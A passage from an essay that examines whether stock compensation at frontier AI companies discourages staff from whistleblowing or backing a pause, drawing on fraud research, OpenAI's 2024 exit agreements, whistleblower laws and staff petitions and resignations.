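| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| The same companies, during it | 2.49% |
| The same companies, after its discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
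| Misreporting companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

Fortune (2017) puts the difference between misreporting companies and others at 14 percent, much less than the table implies, perhaps because that figure is adjusted for other differences between the companies. The gap in the last two rows is more relevant to AI companies. Staff had received 78 percent more options where nobody blew the whistle than where someone did.

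An employee who exposes inflated profits lowers the value of their own options, so the options may have discouraged employees from speaking up. But Call and colleagues described their evidence as "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone had kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agreed and found some of the results puzzling. Companies that inflate their profits might grant more options for other reasons. A company short of cash might be more tempted to inflate its profits and more likely to pay its staff in options, or the inflated share price might make options a cheap way to pay people.

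Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, found that companies which gave ordinary staff more options did more to make their profits look better, for example by producing excess inventory or offering customers lenient credit. They tested Sloan's two explanations on this related question, and neither accounted for the results. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), they report that the link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker where the board was more independent. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and most of them can do little to move its stock, though a safety evaluator whose report could stop a major release is an exception.

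Sloan's explanations also do little to show why staff with more options blew the whistle less, but loyalty might be a reason. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research in which people who cared more about loyalty to their immediate group were less likely to report wrongdoing. If companies that are generous with options also have more loyal staff, those staff might have stayed quiet even without the options.

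An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In the draft paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people who had received stock options to imagine a manager who gets 80 percent of their pay in options and discovers accounting fraud. Participants rated their own likelihood of reporting the fraud to an anonymous hotline at 5.69 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. A control group of 216 people averaged 5.85, which was not significantly different. This is weak evidence that options make no difference, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and 57 percent of the control group had also held options at some time.

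The terms of the options mattered more. People were most willing to report the fraud, at 6.04, when the options were already profitable and the manager could exercise a quarter of them the next day. Of the participants who could sell, 65 percent said they would do so on discovering the fraud, and 85 percent of those asked knew that this was insider trading. Those who intended to sell were no more likely to report the fraud than those who did not, which is evidence against the idea that people were more willing to report because they planned to sell before the price fell.

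Much of the stock at Anthropic is still locked up or unvested, so its holders are more like managers with restricted stock than managers who can sell freely. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared these two groups. It found that restricted stock could make managers more willing to blow the whistle if large rewards were available for doing so, but less willing without such rewards. Someone who persuades an AI company to pause normally receives no reward, so their situation is closer to that of the managers without rewards.

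Options may also affect how much risk staff are willing to take, depending on the options' terms. Scheetz and colleagues cite one study in which risk-taking increased when options had longer to run, and another in which companies invested less in research when the options' value was very sensitive to the share price. Neither result supports a general claim that stock makes people reckless.

### Rewards as large as the fortunes at AI companies

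Most of these studies involve far less money than AI staff have at stake. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) is an exception. Dyck, Morse and Zingales read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed it. Among frauds not revealed by the companies' own management, employees exposed 17 percent, more than any other group, and shareholders exposed 3 percent.

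In healthcare, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and American law lets someone who reports fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In three cases that had settled, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The difference between healthcare and other industries remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for two other possible explanations, regulation and flatter management.

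Those three rewards average $46.7 million, close to the $44 million average holding at Anthropic. If the prospect of that much money leads people to speak up, the prospect of losing it could plausibly keep them quiet. The comparison is inexact because the rewards were uncertain and took five to ten years to arrive, whereas a fall in the share price is immediate. The study also included only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a few cases could change the percentages noticeably.

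Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees with valuable options behaved like investors who want to uncover fraud, and found no sign that they did. But they counted employees as having valuable options if the average holding at their company was above $6,699. The average Anthropic holding is more than 6,000 times that.

The harm a loss does to someone's wellbeing grows more slowly than the size of the loss. Suppose one employee expects to have $1 million to spend over their lifetime, including $6,699 in options, and another expects $10 million, including $5 million in stock. A 30 percent fall in the value of these holdings costs the first about $2,000 and the second $1.5 million, roughly 750 times as much. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the second employee's loss is only about 80 times as bad. That is still far beyond the range in which anyone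 has measured the effect of staff options, and the prospect of such a loss could change behaviour even if small holdings have no effect.

### Hidden fraud and an open debate

Accounting fraud is secret, so one employee's silence can keep it hidden for years. AI staff argue openly about whether their companies should pause, and if one engineer says nothing, thousands of others can still speak. The research on whistleblowing is therefore most relevant to an evaluator who has an alarming test result that few others have seen. The experiments on judgement apply more widely, because everyone in an open debate still has to interpret uncertain evidence.

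AI staff who fear dying in a catastrophe have a selfish reason to speak up. People who expose fraud sometimes have a weaker one, the wish to avoid legal liability, which Dyck and colleagues thought played a part in 35 percent of the cases in which they knew the whistleblower's name. But unlike liability, which falls on particular people, extinction would affect everyone, so an employee can hope somebody else will prevent it. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and certain incentives affect judgement more than distant and unlikely ones. Staff can see the share price every day, so it might influence them more than a rational comparison with the risk of death would suggest.

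In research described by Chicago Booth, concern for other people was the strongest predictor of whistleblowing, ahead of motivation at work or worry about one's job. Many people join AI companies because they worry about what the technology could do to others, which may make them more outspoken than the average employee at a fraudulent company. Money can work alongside such motives. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), rewards increased whistleblowing without substantially weakening the effect of expected social approval or disapproval.

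Fear of the employer can undo these effects. Dyck and colleagues could name fewer than twenty whistleblowers, 82 percent of whom said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* describes an experiment in which rewards increased people's trust in the organisation, and so their willingness to report fraud internally, only when the threat of retaliation was low. In NC State (2015), a researcher similarly advises companies to concentrate on protection that staff trust, because offering money can discourage people who think the amount is too small. For an employee with most of their wealth in company stock, such protection would have to cover the stock as well as the job.

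## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

For several years OpenAI used its control over employees' stock to stop them from criticising it after they left. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made the practice public in May 2024. The case shows how a company can use stock to silence someone who already thinks it should pause. The pressure came from OpenAI's power to take or freeze a person's stock, not from the ordinary risk of a lower share price.

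### What departing staff had to sign

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in mid-May 2024. Outsiders wondered why so few former staff would talk about the company. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) explained that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. People who signed the agreement also could not admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested PPUs, the profit units that OpenAI gave staff instead of shares.

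Piper's follow-up in Vox on 22 May drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A separation letter told departing employees that to keep their vested units, they had 60 days to sign a release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims. In at least two cases, though, the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, but a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

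Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, found that OpenAI gave people more time when they pushed back. A lawyer who drafts such agreements contacted him to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard. The lawyer thought that employees who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but considered a seven-day deadline unacceptable and 21 days more typical. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called it "egregious and unusual" to threaten equity that had already vested.

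The threat had a basis in the incorporation documents of the holding company for staff equity. According to Vox and to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI's documents contained these terms:

- A leaver who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units.
- OpenAI could reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".
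- OpenAI could decide which holders took part in tender offers.
- OpenAI could buy back a leaver's units at any time for their "fair market value".

The last term worried former employees, who told CNBC that they had to report a fair market value of $0 to the tax authorities whenever they received units. They asked whether OpenAI could therefore take their units for nothing. Units that share only in future profits commonly count as worthless for tax purposes when granted, so the reported value did not determine what a fair price would be years later. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0.

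### How earned pay became a bond

Employers often offer departing employees severance pay in exchange for their silence. Someone who turns down $50,000 of severance loses nothing they already had. OpenAI instead offered to let departing employees keep the units they had already earned if they agreed to stay silent. This cost the company nothing, but refusing could cost an employee millions of dollars. The units served as a bond, money that a person forfeits if they break a promise. Because the agreement was secret, many employees had earned their units before they knew that OpenAI would ask for the promise.

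A threat to cancel vested equity can deter criticism even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a departing employee has $2 million in vested units and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel them and win in court. Criticising the company then has an expected cost of $400,000. The amount at stake also grows with the company's value. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in early 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025, so the same units would have risen to about $12.5 million, ignoring dilution and the old profit cap.

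Ordinary stock deters criticism much less than the exit agreement did. If a former employee's article lowered the share price by 1 percent, a $2 million holding would lose $20,000, and other shareholders would lose in proportion. Under the exit agreement, the writer alone could lose the whole $2 million. The OpenAI case is strong evidence that a company can silence people if it controls their stock, but much weaker evidence that fear of a lower share price would silence them.

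The agreement restricted what people could say after leaving OpenAI. A safety researcher could leave convinced that the company should stop training more capable models, sign the agreement to keep the stock, and never make that case in public. The stock could keep the researcher quiet without changing their views on the danger or a pause.

The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them. According to the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had prevented hundreds of former staff from criticising it. The post describes a workaround borrowed from internet companies. Some of these companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret demand for customer data, and delete the statement if they receive one. Former staff could similarly state that they had signed no secret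 non-disparagement agreement, and people could draw their own conclusions about those who made no such statement.

Nobody knows how many of the people who signed had something critical to say. One reader of *OpenAI Fallout* doubted that many people would give up millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would notice. Another, who had family money and tried to care about humanity's future, said they would have considered refusing but would probably have signed. The first reader also thought that little of what former staff could reveal would help much with AI safety. That may be true of technical secrets, but former staff's opinions are useful in a debate over whether a company should pause.

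### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his vested equity, which he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity's value at nearly $2 million. By those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000.

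In return, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and he was a little scared of media attention. He wrote on LessWrong that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another user asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money to charity. One reply was that someone who had promised not to criticise a leading AI company should probably not hold a senior position in AI safety or policy. On that view, he would have lost much of his future influence by signing.

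OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity, so he did not have to forfeit the units. But he had made his decision when he expected to lose them, which makes his criticism more credible.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will speak up even when it costs them a lot of money, but his colleagues' behaviour suggests that such people are rare. Vox reported that most former employees gave in under the pressure. Mowshowitz believes that Kokotajlo was the first departing employee to refuse to sign, although the secrecy makes this hard to check.

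### Exclusion from share sales

When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and warned him in new papers that, without a signature, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged.

Exclusion from tenders could do nearly as much harm as cancellation, because tenders were the only practical way to turn units into cash. It was milder for someone who did not need the cash soon, because they might be able to sell their units if the company ever went public. OpenAI could exclude people from tenders and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

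Even former employees who signed depended on OpenAI's goodwill for years. To take part in a tender, they had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". CNBC reported that in at least two tenders, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, compared with $10 million for current employees. With one tender a year, a former employee with $10 million in units would need five years to sell them all, even if the price never rose.

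Former staff also typically sold months later than current staff, and those who had joined a competitor had to sell through separate private transactions. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid delaying sales by current staff. It also said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, which could have given a competitor confidential financial data. The second reason is plausible, but the rules still made it costly to leave for a competitor.

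OpenAI told CNBC in June 2024 that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". The statement left OpenAI free to decide who was eligible. Later that month the company changed its policy so that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tenders.

OpenAI still did not treat current and former employees entirely equally. In the sale to SoftBank that December, about 400 people could sell up to $10 million of stock each (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*). They held $2 billion of eligible stock, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. If people wanted to sell more than that, current employees would have priority, and former employees were guaranteed the chance to sell only $2 million each. OpenAI will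 keep some of this leverage until it goes public.

### The apology and the signatures

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

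The documents make it harder to believe that the leadership didn't know. Kwon's signature was on the letter that made vested units conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Mowshowitz points to a version with Lightcap's signature from as late as 29 April 2024. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

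These terms gave OpenAI unusual power over its employees' main form of wealth, so it would be surprising if nobody had explained them to Altman, although his signature doesn't prove that he read every clause. In a court declaration in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

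No published document contradicts Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity. OpenAI would also have had little reason to take any if nearly everyone gave in to the threat of losing it.

Within days of the apology, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the company had made the same promise in return. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

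Mowshowitz doubted that these assurances were legally binding, because OpenAI had not signed new contracts and had written only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms. The letters also did not rule out excluding people from tender offers. He advised former employees to sell their units at the next opportunity. At first, few people publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them, though those who still felt bound would have had good reason to keep quiet.

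### Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

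By July, OpenAI whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid even private companies to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports.

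Anthropic faced questions about its own contracts that summer. A LessWrong user wrote that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the agreements' effect on public debate was similarly bad.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June. People who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns. This promise did not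 clearly cover other criticism, such as of how the company treated its staff.

### Whistleblower law in 2026

The exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that staff at AI companies needed more legal protection, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. California acted first with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

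*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who the law covers and weakened its safeguards. The final law protects employees, such as safety evaluators, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not protect an engineer who trains models and sees something alarming.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. For example, a model that could help someone attack a hospital network, harming ten people and causing $200 million in damage, would fall below California's threshold but might meet the bill's.

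The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their amendment also covers contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August.

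AI companies sometimes hire outside contractors to test their models. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that Grassley's original bill could leave these contractors unprotected, along with employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

A worker who proved retaliation under the bill could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Someone with a $300,000 salary who was out of work for a year could get $600,000, well below the $2 million in units that Kokotajlo risked. For staff with most of their wealth in equity, the protection would therefore depend heavily on whether courts also compensated them for stock that a company had cancelled or stopped them from selling.

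Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

The bill offers no financial reward for speaking up. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI staff can sometimes use existing securities law instead, for example if a company markets its technology to investors illegally. Anthropic's listing makes this route more relevant, since an employee might discover that the company had misled shareholders about a model's safety. But if Anthropic described the danger accurately and carried on, there might be no breach to report.

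California's law and Grassley's bill protect reports to officials and managers about particular dangers or breaches. They are not designed to protect someone who argues in public for a pause, for example in an article that calls on a company to stop training more capable models. Kokotajlo took his risk to stay free to make that kind of public criticism. Former OpenAI staff who want to make it still rely largely on the promises the company made in 2024.

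## What staff with money at stake have done

OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on people who had already decided to leave. Three other episodes show how staff behaved while they still had a job or a lot of stock to lose: a revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, a petition in July 2026 and a resignation from Anthropic that September.

### The revolt at OpenAI

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, employees were about to sell stock at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, up from $27 billion in an earlier sale. Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which could have closed as soon as December, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to take part expected no sale or a lower price.

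By Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought Altman back, as Rachyl Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Mathews (2023) reported that the letter also called on the directors to resign, and that the share sale would probably fail without Altman. In a statement printed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, put the final proportion at over 95 percent, which would mean that fewer than 40 employees had not signed.

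Altman was back within days, and the sale was not cancelled. OpenAI also opened it to former staff, Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that the company told employees it had finalised a tender, apparently this one.

The revolt is strong evidence that staff have enough power to reverse a decision they dislike, which is one premise of the argument that stock turns staff against a pause. It is weaker evidence about how they would react to a pause, because the board hadn't ordered one. According to Taylor, a review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board did not fire Altman because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired him, said they could no longer believe what he told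 them, including about the company's safety processes. Staff who fought to keep a popular chief executive might accept a halt that he ordered himself, and Altman ordered one for part of OpenAI's work in August 2026.

### Why they signed

Keach Hagey, a reporter interviewed in the podcast series *Artificial* (2024), said staff supported Altman because they found him inspiring, enjoyed the work and thought it historically important, and "were all about to become very rich". The nonprofit law scholar Rose Chan Loui put more weight on the money, saying in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that employees wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit".

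Microsoft had offered to hire everyone at OpenAI, but the staff's threat to move there was largely a bluff, according to Wccftech's summary of a Business Insider report. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) lists the possible loss of money among the reasons staff didn't want to move, along with Microsoft's slower and more bureaucratic culture. Best of AI, another summary of the same report, puts typical equity packages at $2 million over four years, on top of salaries that started at $300,000. Microsoft had promised verbally to match their pay, but some staff doubted it would. This fits the idea that stock gives employees more reason to fight a decision than to quit over it.

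Two people who signed gave other reasons in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). As a co-founder, he presumably had a large stake in OpenAI, but he had still acted against Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms. If so, concern for safety led her to do the same thing as a colleague who was protecting a $2 million package. But both witnesses were speaking two and a half years later, and few people would admit in court that they had signed for the money.

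Some staff also felt pressure to sign. Toner said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She also said employees heard they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra.

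Each employee had little financial reason to sign. Suppose an employee expected to lose $500,000 if Altman stayed away, and thought one more signature would raise the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing would then have been worth $500 to that employee. Once hundreds of colleagues had signed, the remaining employees probably worried more about being among the few holdouts than about the money.

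However, money may have caused some of the social pressure, because everyone with units to sell gained when a colleague signed. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks social surroundings distort people's views far more than equity does. He could be right about each person who signed in 2023, and stock could still help explain why the people around them all pushed the same way.

The revolt is a poor test of the idea that selling stock gives employees the independence to dissent, because many of them had yet to receive much of the money, which depended on a sale that the firing had endangered.

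### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, staff at several frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its single request is for the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. The signatories note that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and they don't ask any company to slow down now.

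The list had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Simon Willison's blog. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, four of its other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed and wrote that it "seems prudent to have the ability to slow down deliberately". The LessWrong post on employee incentives predicted that people who train frontier models would put up the most effective resistance to a pause.

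Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. If stock exposure were the main influence, Google's staff should have been the most willing to sign, because a coordinated slowdown would hurt Alphabet's shares far less than Anthropic's. The actual order fits better with the view that belief and social ties matter more than stock, since Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. But the signatories are not a random sample, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on more senior staff.

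Signing also put few people in conflict with their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have worried about how their managers would react, or wanted to avoid publicity.

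The financial cost of signing was also tiny. Owen, the hypothetical Anthropic engineer with 60,000 shares, would lose about $697,000 in a two-year coordinated pause. If the petition made such a pause one percentage point more likely, it would cost him about $7,000 on average, and his own signature, one of 1,324, would account for about $5 of that. Even one percentage point may be too high. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

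Endorsing the statement also required little of the companies, because a company can support an international system that may never exist while opposing rules that would soon bind it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of such double-dealing and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

The signatories disagreed about whether to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous but that the option to slow down was important. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

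Mowshowitz admires the wording because it let all these people sign. They did not have to agree that it was time to slow down, or on how great the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks the statement plays down the danger. Because such different people could accept the wording, the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause.

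Signing the petition costs an employee about $5, so it is compatible with the view that stock leads staff to oppose pauses that would cost them a lot. Nolan called the statement striking for an industry under such commercial pressure to keep building, but a signature that costs so little is weak evidence of commitment.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the people who signed, announced in early September, six weeks after signing, that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In his announcement, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

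The whistleblower in Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. This lends some support to the idea that belief in the mission can keep a company from pausing, however much equity its staff own.

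Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its staff have to stay for six before any stock vests. Axios didn't report the size of his grant. Suppose it was the same as Lena's, $2.4 million over four years, and vested evenly. Two more months would then have given him an eighth of it, worth $300,000 at the grant price. He also gave up the rest, which would have taken years to vest.

Leaving was therefore expensive for Coxon, but criticising Anthropic afterwards was not, because he had no Anthropic stock that could lose value. For someone who has been there longer, speaking out is more worrying than leaving. If Owen resigned when the shares were at their listing price, he would forfeit unvested shares worth about $1 million and keep vested ones worth about $4 million. Any criticism that lowered the share price would then cost him money. Coxon's case shows that the prospect of stock doesn't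 hold everyone back, but it is weak evidence about people who already own millions of dollars' worth.

He did still own stock in OpenAI, which he also criticised. A warning that slowed both companies would probably have cost him money, though one that hurt only Anthropic might have made him some. The stock may also have made it easier for him to quit, which would be consistent with the view that equity can help safety-minded staff. Former employees could sell in OpenAI's August tender, but Axios didn't report whether he had.

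The post announcing his resignation already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up his equity, so that sacrifice can't be why so many people noticed his warning.

### Critics who had vested stock

Other researchers, particularly at Google, have resigned over safety. Axios notes that they left after years of work, presumably after their stock had vested. They gave up less by leaving than a new employee with the same grant would have, but they stood to lose more if their warnings hurt the company.

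Rosie Campbell left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when the company dissolved her team, which had studied the risks of AGI. About half the team left rather than take other jobs there. Campbell had worked at OpenAI for years and presumably had some vested units, but she still testified when Musk's lawyers called her. Daniel Kokotajlo had taken a larger risk when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

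Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, criticised the state of AI safety while staying at the company. He publicly backed Coxon's warning less than two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If he owns Anthropic stock, as most of its staff do, he was willing to say things that might put off investors. But he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and a general warning may not lower the stock's value much.

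These people show that employees with stock, or the prospect of it, sometimes speak up, but not how many more would do so without it. People who quit or criticise their employer in public are unusual, and there is no public record of those who stay quiet to protect their stock.

### The people who stayed quiet

About nine in ten of Anthropic's staff had not signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it came out. Some may have opposed it, but others may have been busy, disliked the wording or not known about it.

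Fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet. In October 2026 Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, sent the company's oversight committees an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular. OpenAI defended the dismissals and alleged a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). An employee who keeps quiet after such an episode could be protecting a salary, unvested stock or both, and someone paid entirely in cash could also keep quiet.

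The list of signatories doesn't help to separate these motives, because it gives people's employers and often their job titles, but not how much stock they own. A researcher could look up when the 867 named signatories joined their companies, and compare staff hired just before and just after Anthropic's share price rose in the spring of 2026. But the anonymous signatures would make the comparison less reliable, and people gave up so little by signing that even a strong effect of money might not show up. A confidential survey about a costly unilateral pause would be a much better test, because it would include people who never sign anything.

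The timing of resignations and public criticism could also be evidence of whether stock influences staff. If unvested stock keeps worried staff in their jobs, resignations over safety should be more common just after a vesting date than just before it. Coxon's resignation doesn't fit this pattern, but it is only one case.

If people keep quiet because they fear for the value of their vested stock, more of them should speak up once they have been able to sell. For most of Anthropic's staff, that means after the lockup ends in mid-May 2027. An increase in criticism then wouldn't settle whether this fear had kept them quiet, because having cash could also make people freer to speak. But if thousands of people sell much of their stock and are no more outspoken than before, Thomas's view that equity makes little difference will be much easier to believe.

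## Pay designed to make staff indifferent to a pause

If stock does bias staff against a pause, a company could change how it pays them. Pause-neutral pay is designed to leave an employee neither richer nor poorer if the company pauses. People who worry about staff stock have proposed several versions, and banks and governments have tried related ideas to deal with their own conflicts of interest.

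### The indifference condition

Suppose an employee holds *n* shares. Let *N* be the price of a share if the company doesn't pause, and *P* its price if it does. The employee's wealth is the same either way if a pause brings them a payment of

T = n(N − P)

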